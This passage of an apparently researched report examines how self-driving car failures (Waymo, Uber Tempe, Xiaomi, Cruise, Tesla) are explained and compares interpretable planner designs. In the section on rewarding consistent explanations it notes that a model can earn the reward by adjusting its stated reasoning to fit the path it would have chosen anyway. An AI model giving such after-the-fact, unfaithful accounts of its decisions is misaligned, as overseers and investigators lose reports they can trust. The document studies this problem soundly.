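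The form has a separate field for the cause. Waymo left it blank in the version that NHTSA received on 17 June and again in an amended version on 2 July. In May, Waymo had restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address the root causes, and it began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. It had presumably reached some conclusion by then, but the form does not include one. (The blank field may not mean much in itself. Waymo also left it empty in another recall that spring, and its description of the defect already gives reasons.)

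The remedy also leaves unclear whether the cars failed to recognise the roadworks, gave them too little priority, or both. In June, Waymo promised software improvements for avoiding roadworks and for detecting when a car was inside them, along with additional operational protocols that it did not describe. By July it was more specific, saying that the update improves the recognition of roadworks, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be among them. A company that could not tell whether recognition or prioritisation had failed would sensibly improve both, and slowing down helps in either case. Waymo could find out more by replaying the seven drives with the roadworks marked as recognised from the start, since any car that still drove in must have had a problem with its priorities.

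News coverage simplified the explanation. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* attributed the recall to software that "repeatedly failed to recognize" ramp closures and construction zones. This is a fair summary of the Phoenix cases, but it gives only one of the two possible reasons for what happened in the Bay Area.

Waymo does not mention the weather for any of the 13 entries. That does not prove the roads were dry, but the company would have had little reason to leave rain out if it had contributed. The 13 entries may provide less evidence than 13 unrelated ones would, because five of the Phoenix entries happened on one day and all the Bay Area ones on another. If several cars with similar software met the same cones, one confusing layout could explain all of their entries. Recordings from Waymo cars that passed the same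 sites without entering would help show what made the sites confusing.

### A car that detected the flood

A month earlier, Waymo had recalled 3,791 vehicles over a defect it describes as slowing but not stopping after detecting water that might be too deep to cross. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car detected such water on a flooded road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit on 20 April 2026, slowed down and drove on.

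The car did detect the flood, although a failure to detect it would have been an easy explanation to believe. Waymo does not say how far away the car was at the time, so it may have detected the water later than it should have. But earlier detection would not obviously have helped, because the car responded to possible deep water by driving into it slowly.

Perception could still have contributed. The car detected "potentially untraversable" water, so its estimate of the depth may have been uncertain, and with a better one, the planner might have stopped the car. The form doesn't show whether the planner received a poor estimate or responded poorly to a good one.

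On the day of the incident, Waymo introduced its first remedy, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This reduces the danger without changing how a car detects water or responds to it, so it gives no clue to the cause of the incident. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the form.

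### The Tempe crash, second by second

The 2018 crash in Tempe, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, has a much more detailed public record and attracted several explanations. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported from the NTSB's preliminary findings that the vehicle detected the woman about six seconds before hitting her but did not slow down because its built-in emergency braking was disabled. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the probable cause as the human operator looking at her phone instead of monitoring the road and the system, and lists Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors.

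NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* includes a timeline of what the software recorded. The table below gives the main entries, with speeds converted to km/h.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | not given | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
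| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary and along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 71 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 69 km/h | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |
| 0.2 | 64 km/h | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The disabled braking can explain at most a small part of the software's late reaction. For 4.4 s after first detecting the woman, the software did not place her fully in the car's path, so there was no planned emergency braking to disable. When it recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 m from her. Even if the brakes had responded instantly, stopping in that distance would have required deceleration of more than 8 m/s², above the system's limit of 7 m/s².

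However, the vehicle also had emergency braking built by Volvo, which used its own radar. Uber's system switched this braking off whenever it was driving. Volvo's system might have reacted sooner, and the NTSB found that switching it off had removed a layer of safety. The disabled braking may therefore be a good explanation of why the death was not prevented, but not of why Uber's software reacted so late. The operator's distraction likewise helps explain why nobody intervened in time, but it had no effect on how the software classified the pedestrian.

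The speeds could also have misled an investigator. The car slowed from 72 to 69 km/h before the software recognised the emergency, and to 64 km/h by the time the software planned to slow down for the woman. According to the NTSB, the car was slowing for a right turn on its route, and the software had planned the slowdown 3.6 s before impact. An investigator with only the speeds and the classifications might have concluded that the car began to react to the woman about 1.5 s before impact.

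The record is incomplete even on what the car did in the last fraction of a second. The software planned a slowdown for the pedestrian with 0.2 s left before impact, and the operator took the steering wheel with 0.02 s left. Because of a slight communication delay, the NTSB could not tell whether the slowdown began before she took over.

The timeline shows that the classification kept changing, but the system's design explains why this mattered. The software discarded an object's tracking history at each change, treated unknown objects as stationary, and made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. With this information, the NTSB could explain most of the predicted paths in the table. It could not explain from the log why the software alternated between "vehicle" and "unknown object".

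The investigators depended heavily on Uber, which supplied a summary of the data and a playback of the sensor recordings. One of its managers also belonged to the three-person group that investigated the vehicle's automation. But the NTSB itself examined the sensor output to build the timeline, so it did not simply repeat Uber's account.

### Xiaomi's timeline at a lane closure

Three university students died on 29 March 2025 when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at roadworks in Anhui, China. The car was using Xiaomi's assisted driving system, which left the driver responsible. According to Jiemian, Xiaomi said the roadworks had closed part of the road and diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway. The car detected an obstacle, gave a warning and began to slow. The driver then took over, braked and steered.

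Xiaomi released partial driving data, according to KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*. The data show that the car was travelling at 116 km/h before the warning, the driver took over within a second of it, and the car crashed at 97 km/h about three seconds later. Global Times, citing the company's log, reports that the warning came two to four seconds before the collision.

Those two seconds of uncertainty make a large difference to how hard the car needed to brake. If it slowed steadily from 116 to 97 km/h, it was about 60 m from the barrier at the start of a two-second warning, or 120 m for a four-second one. Stopping from 116 km/h within 60 m would have taken a deceleration of 8.7 m/s², near the limit for tyres on a dry road. Within 120 m, 4.3 m/s² would have been enough if braking had begun at once. The car's actual deceleration averaged between 1.3 and 2.6 m/s². The published figures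 therefore don't show whether harder braking could have prevented the collision or the warning came too late for any braking to work.

Xiaomi's timeline also doesn't show whether the car detected the roadworks late. Gizmochina (2025) gives the time of detection as 10:44:24 p.m., about 17 minutes after the driver switched on the assistance. The timeline does not record when the first signs or cones came into view, so nobody can calculate the delay from it. The "obstacle" detected could also have been the barrier itself, in which case the system may never have recognised the roadworks as roadworks.

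Several explanations for a late detection sound reasonable. It was dark, and according to Gizmochina, this version of the car relied on cameras and lacked the lidar of more expensive versions. The car may also have detected cones earlier without recognising that they closed its lane. Xiaomi rightly does not choose between these explanations, since the released data could not support any of them. But a list that starts with the car's warning and continues with the driver's actions can easily focus readers on whether the driver reacted well. An investigator would also want data from the minute before the warning.

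### What Cruise left out

An accurate explanation can still mislead by leaving out facts. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her 20 feet (6 m), according to Fortune (2024). In some of its early communications with regulators, Cruise said only that the car had stopped after hitting her.

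The statement was true, since the car had stopped, but it left out the dragging, the part of the incident that most needed explaining. Cruise later acknowledged that California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the department believed Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

Cruise had a recording of the whole sequence and played it, or tried to, in meetings with regulators, but technical problems stopped some of them from seeing the car pull over. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* summarises an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which found that Cruise had not pointed out the dragging aloud. The firm also found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead.

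Quinn Emanuel had an interest in the outcome of its review, since its clients included both Cruise and General Motors, as the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes. He also points out that Cruise mentioned the pullover and the dragging in a later written report to NHTSA, so what it left out varied between accounts.

The technical explanation also changed with the level of detail. In November 2023, Cruise told NHTSA that its "Collision Detection Subsystem" could make a car pull over when it should stay still, for example after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering consultancy Exponent found that the car had failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car hit her, and made an error about its own position. Exponent thus identified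 the mistakes that led to the harmful response Cruise had described. Correcting only the rule for pulling over would have left a car that could still misjudge where a person was.

### Recovering the record in *Benavides v. Tesla*

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the lawyers first had to find the car's record of the crash. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe in the Florida Keys, and the Tahoe struck and killed Naibel Benavides. According to Electrek (2025), which drew on the trial transcript, the car bundled its sensor video and other data into a single file within about three minutes of the crash, then uploaded the file to Tesla and deleted its own copy.

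Tesla told the plaintiffs that it could not find the data. Their lawyers then asked for help from a hacker known as greentheonly, who had experience recovering data from damaged Teslas. As FlowingData (2025) recounts from the *Washington Post*, he opened a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents and found the crash data within minutes, marked for deletion but still readable. The computer's records also showed that Tesla had received the uploaded data, but not why it had failed to produce it.

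TechSpot's *Hacker's intervention exposes Tesla crash records, shifts legal precedent* reports that the recovered data showed the system registering the pedestrians. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs also argued that data and video showed Autopilot detecting the Tahoe without warning the driver. If so, "the car could not see the Tahoe" would have been a false explanation, though it might have sounded likely for a crash at night or on an unfamiliar road.

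Detection without a warning still has several possible causes. The software could have detected the Tahoe too late, given it a low confidence score, or placed it outside the car's path. A driver can also override some assistance systems by pressing the accelerator. If an object appears in the data, the system registered something, but determining why it gave no warning would require the scores, the predicted path and the rules for issuing a warning.

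Tesla's main defence concerned the driver's responsibility. Fortune reports that the company denied nearly all the allegations and said it expects drivers to follow its warnings and be ready to intervene. As in Tempe, failures by both the driver and the software could have contributed to the death. The case led to a $243 million ruling against Tesla in 2025.

### Tesla crashes in poor visibility

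NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is the closest of these cases to the rain explanation, because it concerns whether poor visibility led to crashes. Despite its name, FSD requires a driver to supervise it. NHTSA opened the inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes. In March 2026, it moved the inquiry to a more advanced stage covering about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. The conditions included sun glare, fog and airborne dust.

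NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD did not detect that the conditions had impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, and in each one FSD "lost track of or never detected" a vehicle ahead.

The "or" matters here, as it did in Waymo's recall, because engineers would look for the weakness in a different part of the software for each failure. If the car never detected the vehicle ahead, its cameras may not have been able to show it. If the car detected the vehicle and then lost track of it, the rule for deleting a track after a few missed detections could have contributed. Glare could have started the problem in either case.

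The inquiry also concerns two separate failures. FSD did not detect a vehicle, and it did not detect that its cameras had a poor view. The second failure could matter even if no camera software could have detected the vehicle, because an earlier warning would have given the driver time to brake. Tesla began developing an update to FSD's detection of poor visibility on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA. The dates suggest a connection, but they do not show that Tesla had found that a weakness in the software caused the crash.

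In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent in July, NHTSA asked for measurements that an investigator would need. It asked how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility after something begins to obscure the view, and how long it then takes to warn the driver. It also asked for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. An engineer could use those figures to estimate how much warning time each condition removes.

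Rain is not on that list. The letter defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and a footnote says that wipers may clear "general rain". If the invented car had been using FSD, the steady rain it drove through might therefore have been outside the scope of the inquiry. The definition seems a reasonable way to limit an investigation, but it is not evidence that rain has little effect. Water can briefly blur the view between passes of the wipers.

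The nine crashes also can't show how much poor visibility increases the risk, because NHTSA selected them for having happened in poor visibility. A comparison would need the miles that FSD drove in fog or glare, but NHTSA asks for mileage by month, driving mode and vehicle model, not by weather. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly, which the regulator believes could have led to under-reporting.

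Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. According to Electrek (2026), the inquiry is in the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or presses for a recall, and by early December NHTSA had announced neither. Public crash records may not make up for the lack of a decision, because redactions in the federal records limit what outsiders can learn. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further deaths in crashes where a report listed one of Tesla's systems as engaged, but that does not show that the system caused the crash.

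### From what happened to why

The table compares what the public accounts contain. They are most informative about events and much less so about causes.

| Incident | Detection and timing | Response | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, roadworks | Roadworks possibly not recognised, no times given | Cars drove in | Whether recognition or prioritisation failed in each Bay Area car |
| Waymo, flood | Water detected, no time given | Slowed and drove on | Why the car did not stop |
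| Uber, Tempe | First detected 5.6 s before impact, with later classifications timed | Emergency response suppressed for 1 s | Why the classification kept changing |
| Xiaomi SU7 | Obstacle warning 2 to 4 s before impact | Began to slow, then driver took over | Why the warning did not come sooner |
| Cruise | Collision wrongly classified as a side impact | Stopped, then pulled over | Why the car misjudged her location and its own |
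| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Pedestrians registered, and the Tahoe according to the plaintiffs | No warning, according to the plaintiffs | Why the system did not warn the driver |
| Tesla, poor visibility | Vehicle ahead lost or never detected in some crashes | Late warning or none | Whether poor visibility caused each failure |

More detailed logs would fill some of the gaps. Xiaomi could publish its data from the minute before the warning, and Waymo could state when each car first detected a cone. Recording data more often would not fill the others. Tempe has the best timeline of the seven, but even if the wet logs of Cases A and B were as detailed, they would not show whether the invented car would have braked sooner in the dry.

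Uber did go beyond the log in one respect, by running the sensor data from the crash through a later version of its software at the NTSB's request. That version dated from September 2018, six months after the crash. Uber reported that it would have recognised the woman as a pedestrian about 88 m away, 4.5 s before the original time of impact, and would have begun braking more than 4 s before impact. A car travelling at about 20 m/s can stop within 80 m by braking gently, at 2.5 m/s².

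This result is strong evidence that the sensors had captured enough information to avoid the crash, although it came from Uber and depended on its simulation. An explanation that blamed darkness for hiding the pedestrian would have been hard to defend. The result is weaker evidence about which fault in the old software mattered, because the new version made several changes, including keeping an object's tracking history when its classification changed and no longer suppressing emergency braking. The new version also classified the pedestrian correctly, which keeping her tracking history would not by itself explain. Uber could have tested the effect of discarding the history by changing only that rule in the old software and running the same data again.

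Tesla has given NHTSA a less definite answer to a similar question. Its analysis found that the update for recognising poor visibility "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. That could mean an earlier warning, a less severe collision or no collision at all. By Tesla's account, the update would apparently have made no difference in the other six crashes, though glare or fog may still have hidden the vehicle ahead.

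In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for more analysis of another update, which changes how FSD processes the raw light readings from its cameras. For each crash, Tesla must assess whether that update would have improved detection and the car's response, or explain why it cannot tell. A good answer would have to assess detection and response separately, because a car that detects a vehicle sooner may still not brake sooner.

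## Can a car be built so that its explanation is part of its decision?

Incident records often show what a car did but not why, and an explanation added later may be wrong. Engineers could instead design the car so that it must compute a reason before choosing a path, and then record that reason. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made an influential case for such designs in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow. Rudin argues that if a separate explanation matched the black box in every case, it would amount to the same model, and nobody would need the black box. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and users can't tell which ones. The decision trees in Omeiza's thesis, for example, predicted the wrong action in a quarter of test frames.

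Rudin also disputes the assumption that an understandable model must be less accurate, particularly when its inputs are already meaningful quantities. Her argument therefore applies more easily to a planner, whose inputs are meaningful entries in the perception system's list of objects, than to a detector, whose inputs are camera pixels. Four recent designs try to connect the explanation to the decision, and they differ greatly in how closely they do so.

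### Concepts that score the paths

CW-Net (concept-wrapper network) comes from MIT and the driverless-car company Motional. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues described it in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. *Nature* published the work on 2 September 2026, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

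The planner in the preprint receives perception's list of objects and generates 146 candidate paths. A network encodes each candidate, together with the scene, as a list of numbers z. In the original planner, a final layer R turns z into a score, and the car follows the path with the highest score. CW-Net puts a classifier C in between and replaces the final layer with a new one, R′:

original score = R(z)

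CW-Net score = R′(C(z))

The classifier outputs a value for each of up to ten concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and R′ receives only these values. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys such designs, known as concept bottleneck models. A screen in the car shows the concept values for the chosen path as percentages. The CW-Net team trained only the two new layers, to predict concept labels and to choose the same path as the original planner. In simulation, no driving measure changed by much more than 1%.

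The researchers then tried CW-Net in a real car on a closed course, with an experienced safety driver. The car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. But just before each stop, the screen showed a high probability for "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place. As in the invented glare case, the explanation was faithful to the car's decision but wrong about the world.

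In another test, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed and began engaging the system at lower speeds. A later analysis found that perception had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked the inputs to account for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the rider. A separate rule-based safety system had stopped the car. CW-Net had therefore revealed a serious fault in the planner, but its concepts could not have explained the stop to a passenger, because the planner did not cause it.

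The third case is weaker evidence for the design because the explanation was post-hoc. The team used a variant in which the original planner drove and the concept classifier only ran alongside it. The car stopped near a passenger pick-up area, and the screen showed parked vehicles as the cause. The support for this explanation is that the car drove on after the driver moved it away from those vehicles.

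The researchers also showed videos of the three events to 120 people and asked how far they agreed with the driver's mistaken first impression, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who saw CW-Net's explanations averaged 3.4, compared with 5.5 for those who read only that the car had learned from human drivers. The study included a fourth event, in which the car braked unexpectedly and the screen again indicated a stopped vehicle. The team left it out of the results after tracing the braking to a failure in the component that generates candidate paths. The concepts can only rank those paths, so they can't explain a failure to generate a good one. The explanation still changed participants' minds, so they evidently could not tell that it didn't account for the braking.

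In larger online studies using situations recorded in Las Vegas, the explanations also helped people predict what the car would do, according to MIT News. This is a better test because predictions can be checked against what the car does.

Another weakness is that a concept's name may not describe what its value represents. When the classifier reported "approaching stopped vehicle" on new data, the label agreed only 20% of the time, and for "close to another vehicle" only 10%. Kenny and colleagues argue that such errors are useful to know about because the car acts on them. This is true if the name describes the value correctly, but a "close to another vehicle" value that is high mostly when no vehicle is close may represent something else. MIT News describes a known problem called information leakage, in which a concept-based model uses information beyond its named concepts. CW-Net seems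 susceptible to this. It apparently picked the same path as the original planner about 95% of the time, from 146 candidates, although several of its concepts, such as "stop sign", describe the scene and not the path. Small differences in the concept values probably carry information that the names don't describe.

### Training text from a rule-based planner

Driving VLAs usually learn from reasons that a person or an AI model inferred from a recording. These reasons are guesses, even when the labelling rules hide what happened next. In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead took the reasons from planners that run on written rules, so nobody had to infer them.

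The researchers ran three such planners in a simulator. One keeps a safe gap to whatever is ahead, another adds rules for changing lanes, and the last generates candidate paths, rejects the unsafe ones and scores the rest. For each moment, they saved the path and the planner's internal record, then converted the record into text about the scene, the active constraint, the candidates and the decision. In one example, the text uses the planner's own numbers to explain that the car brakes at 0.28 m/s² because a red light is 11.6 m ahead and the car needs a gap of 12.9 m. The researchers then trained a small vision-language model, Qwen3.5-4B, to produce both the text and the path from camera images and the car's recent motion.

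Training on the text made the paths more accurate. With three cameras, the displacement error over three seconds was 0.47 m without text, 0.28 m with a short version and 0.26 m with a detailed one. With eight cameras, the errors were 0.54, 0.27 and 0.26 m. The model without text did worse with more cameras, which suggests that it trained poorly and that the comparison overstates the benefit of the text. The error was also measured against the rule-based planners' paths, so a low error shows that the model imitated the planners well, but not necessarily that it drove well.

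Gao and colleagues describe the resulting reasoning as tied to the action "by construction". That is true of the rule-based planner, whose calculation of a 12.9 m gap determined how hard it braked. The trained network learned to imitate the text and the path without running that calculation, and it could produce the path from the images and motion without using the text. The paper reports no experiment in which the researchers edited the text and checked whether the path changed to match. Better accuracy doesn't show that the path depends on the text either, because practice in writing about gaps and red lights may help the network represent a scene even if it doesn't use the text to produce the path.

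An engineer could check this more easily than with most driving VLAs, because the rule-based planner still exists. Running it on the same scene would show whether the network had stated the right gap and braked as the rule requires. Changing the stated distance to the red light from 11.6 m to 40 m would show whether the path depends on it. (Converting records to text can also introduce errors. In the detailed version of the red-light example, the final step calls for braking and then describes the car as already stopped and holding steady.)

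### Rewarding consistent explanations

Another approach keeps the network's structure but rewards explanations that fit its behaviour. Alpamayo 1.5's reinforcement learning already rewarded agreement between text and path. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, went further and checked five requirements. The description of the scene must fit the camera image, the justification must follow from the description, the stated decision must follow from the justification, and the path must fit both the decision and the justification.

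Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large Google model, judged these links in 40,000 examples, some of which the researchers had deliberately corrupted. They trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, on those judgments, then used its scores as a reward while training a driving VLA. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, 61.4% of the VLA's outputs passed all five checks. A reward for matching expert reasoning, similar to NVIDIA's, gave 57.5%, and a reward for path accuracy alone gave 43.4%. The displacement error was slightly higher with Pinocchio's reward (4.32 m) than with the path-accuracy reward (4.17 m).

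Gemini also judged the final outputs, so the model may partly have learned what Gemini accepts. But in a sample of 100 examples, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human judges 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

A more basic problem is that an explanation can pass all five checks without being faithful, just as text can agree with the path without being faithful. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge this and give a short proof that if a model computes its path only through its text, every link must be consistent, but the reverse does not follow. Training may widen the gap between consistency and faithfulness, since a model can earn the reward by adjusting its text to fit the path it would have chosen anyway. For full faithfulness, they require that the car turn right when the decision "keep lane" is overwritten with "turn right",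 and that the images have no other route by which they could restore the original path. They consider this impractical to train for directly and measure consistency instead.

The paper's own results suggest that the images have such a route. The researchers used Gemini to add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. The Pinocchio-trained model's path responded appropriately in 21 scenes (31.8%), but its text did so in only 12 (18.2%). In at least nine scenes, therefore, the path responded appropriately and the text did not. Some of those paths may have slowed for other reasons, but one would not expect this result if the path depended on the text alone. The path and text both responded, and for the right reason, in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The paper presents this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but it amounts to about five scenes against three.

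### Rules that act on stated facts

Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, keep the explanation outside the network and let it influence the path only through written rules. An end-to-end planner proposes 32 paths. A separate vision-language model fills in a fact sheet about the same scene, such as the colour of the traffic light, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the free distance before the car must stop. Five rules then remove any path that conflicts with the sheet, for example by running more than 3 m past the free distance. The planner uses the highest-ranked remaining path, or its original choice if none remain.

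The researchers call this a fact check, but it checks only whether paths fit the stated facts. If the sheet misdescribes the scene, the rules enforce the error. The design does guarantee that every change to the path has a known cause, which an engineer can look up.

On a benchmark of difficult scenes called navhard, the rules raised the planner's driving score from 41.2 to 43.6 out of 100. To test whether the facts caused this gain, a control switched to the planner's next-best path in the same frames without using any facts. The rules beat this control by 2.0 points, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 4.2, so some or all of the gain could come from choosing a different path when the planner was doing badly. With exact facts from maps and annotations, the margin over the equivalent control was 3.6 points, and the interval excluded zero. Correct facts seem to help, but the model's own facts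 may not be accurate enough.

The rules changed the path in 1,221 frames, and the simulator confirmed the stated reason in only 40% of them. In real scenes where the car had to stop, the model described the way as clear 20% of the time. A missed fact is worse for an investigator than a false one because it triggers no rule and leaves no path change to look up. Further training made several kinds of fact more accurate, but the gain on navhard fell from 2.4 points to 1.2.

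Jain and colleagues also gave the same facts to two learned components without specifying how to use them. One component changed its choice in more than a third of frames when the facts were missing, so it did use them. But its chosen path followed the fact sheet in only about half the frames, and its driving did not improve. An explanation can therefore influence a decision without making it consistent with what the explanation states, as ORION's response to shuffled words also showed.

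### Does an understandable planner drive worse?

Current scores only partly support the usual reply to Rudin, which is that neural networks drive better than anything people can read, and that a safer car is worth more than a well-explained one. In a comparison that Jain and colleagues compiled, PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that scores candidate paths, reaches 56.6 on navhard, and the best camera-based system reaches 56.3. But PDM-Closed received exact information about the road and traffic, while the others had to work from images. The comparison suggests that written rules can plan about as well as a network when perception is perfect. It doesn't show how well the rules would cope with cones that enter the list late or in the wrong place. A fair test would give them the output of a real perception system.

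Written rules also have gaps. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, each of the three rule-based planners scored best in some types of scene, so a car might need several planners and a rule for choosing among them. Gao and colleagues say driverless fleets already work this way, but they cite no evidence, and Waymo describes a large learned model at the centre of its system.

CW-Net keeps most of the network, so it avoids having to choose between rules and networks. Its results were nearly unchanged, which is encouraging, but the comparison was with a planner that *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) calls an earlier experimental version with notable gaps. In simulated starts from a standstill, about 19% of that planner's runs ended in an at-fault collision. It remains untested whether a better planner could pass its decisions through ten concepts without performing worse.

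The fact sheet makes the planner measurably worse at ordinary driving. Jain and colleagues improved their planner with components that read no facts, then added only the rule about free distance. The score on navhard rose by 0.3 points, which is within the noise, and the score on a benchmark of more routine scenes fell by 2.0. In a separate analysis of the routine scenes, the rule raised the score by 3.7 points on the 344 where the original planner had failed and lowered it by 2.1 on the rest, mostly by shortening paths that were already safe. Rudin's argument is strongest where a wrong decision has serious consequences, and by that standard a small loss of progress in routine scenes may be acceptable. A stronger objection is that the rule improved the score on the difficult scenes by about as much when it used facts from a different scene.

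### What the designs could report about the late braking

Suppose engineers built the invented car in each of these ways. The passenger's explanation mentions rain and late detection. A third possibility is that the car recognised the closure but prioritised another hazard, such as a van close behind.

| Design | Low visibility | Late recognition of the closure | Priority to another hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
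| CW-Net | No, the planner receives only a list of objects | Yes, with an added concept for a closed lane | Yes, by changing a concept and rescoring the paths |
| Neuro-Symbolic Drive | No, the training records assume good information | As text, with unknown influence on the path | As text, with unknown influence on the path |
| Consistency reward | Only if the model happens to mention it | As text, with unknown influence on the path | As text, with unknown influence on the path |
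| Rules on stated facts | Only with an added entry and rule | Yes, from the changing free distance | Only where a rule removed a path |

None of the designs, as built, would report low visibility. The rule-based planners behind Neuro-Symbolic Drive ran in simulation and did not rely on a camera that rain could blur, so the training text has no examples of driving with poor visibility. If rain has hidden the cones in the image, a consistency check against that same image may wrongly accept "the road ahead is clear" as accurate.

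The fact sheet would be the easiest to extend. Engineers could add an entry for how far ahead the cameras can show a cone, and a rule that limits the car to a speed from which it can stop within that distance. A report of low visibility would then be part of the decision, because it would have slowed the car. The report would still often be wrong, since even the model that Yan and colleagues trained to judge what sensors can observe made many errors in rain.

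When a car recognises roadworks late, the existing rules would already let an engineer work out how earlier recognition would have changed its braking, without replaying the drive. An ordinary log doesn't allow this. The planner's paths cover four seconds, or 100 m at the invented car's speed of 25 m/s. A path that holds this speed breaks the free-distance rule only when the free distance falls below 97 m. If the planner would not brake by itself, the rule would make it brake at 97 m on a dry day, even if the fact sheet had listed the closure since 150 m, and at 90 m in rain. Rain would have delayed detection by 2.4 s but braking by only 0.3 s, and the deceleration needed would have been 4.0 m/s² instead of 3.7. The engineer would still need another source for the dry detection distance, because a fact sheet from the wet drive doesn't contain it.

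CW-Net would need a new concept, "lane closed ahead". If the perception system listed the cones at 130 m but this concept activated only at 90 m, the planner was slow to recognise the closure. If both happened at 90 m, as in the wet drives of Cases A and B, the record would be as ambiguous as before.

A readable decision would help most in showing what the car gave priority to. Waymo's recall report leaves open whether its cars in the Bay Area failed to recognise the roadworks or gave priority to avoiding other hazards. A planner like PDM-Closed keeps the scores of its candidate paths and its reasons for rejecting others, so its record could show that it had ranked a stopping path below one that drove on. With CW-Net, an engineer could take a moment when the concept "lane closed ahead" was high and the car kept going, set "close to another vehicle" to zero for every candidate path, and rescore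 them. If a braking path then won, the nearby vehicle had made the difference, insofar as the concept's name can be trusted.

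## What weight do regulators, courts and passengers give to such explanations?

A regulator or court that hears "rain delayed detection" may be dealing with any of three kinds of evidence. The car may have stored a record at the time, such as when its perception system first listed a cone. An expert may have reconstructed the drive later, perhaps by replaying it with the rain removed. Or a driving VLA or an explainer program may have generated the sentence. The wording could be the same in all three cases, but an opponent would challenge each kind of evidence differently.

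A record made at the time of the decision is usually the hardest evidence to dispute, because nobody produced it in response to a complaint. An opponent can still ask what the car failed to store, how accurate its clock was and whether anyone could have altered the file. Even an undisputed record shows when the software detected a cone but doesn't explain why it detected it late.

Unlike the record alone, a reconstruction can address what the car would have done on a dry road, but it adds assumptions. An opponent can question the expert in person about the software version, the number of runs and the program that removed the rain.

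A lawyer could ask the model follow-up questions about its explanation, but this would not amount to cross-examination, because the model would also generate its answers after the braking.

### What the car has to record

The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulations include a recorder called a data storage system for automated driving. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research organisation TRL, compares this recorder to an aircraft's black box.

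According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, guidance from the UN working group describes a recorder that stores time-stamped events, such as the system being switched on or leaving the conditions it was designed for. Around a trigger such as a collision, the recorder also stores continuous data, including the vehicle's motion and sensor information. In February 2026, the group approved definitions for recording "detected objects". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that in April the group also agreed to make visual images mandatory, from 7 s before a trigger to 7 s after it.

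Images would help an investigator much more than a list of events, but 7 s may be too short. Suppose the invented car had touched the first cone just as it came to a stop, and the recorder had treated this as a collision. The car would have been braking for 6.2 s by then, so the images would begin just under 100 m from the cones. On a dry day, the car would have detected the cones at 150 m. Nearly all of the stretch where rain might have delayed detection would be missing. (If the car had hit the cones without braking, the same 7 s would have covered 175 m.)

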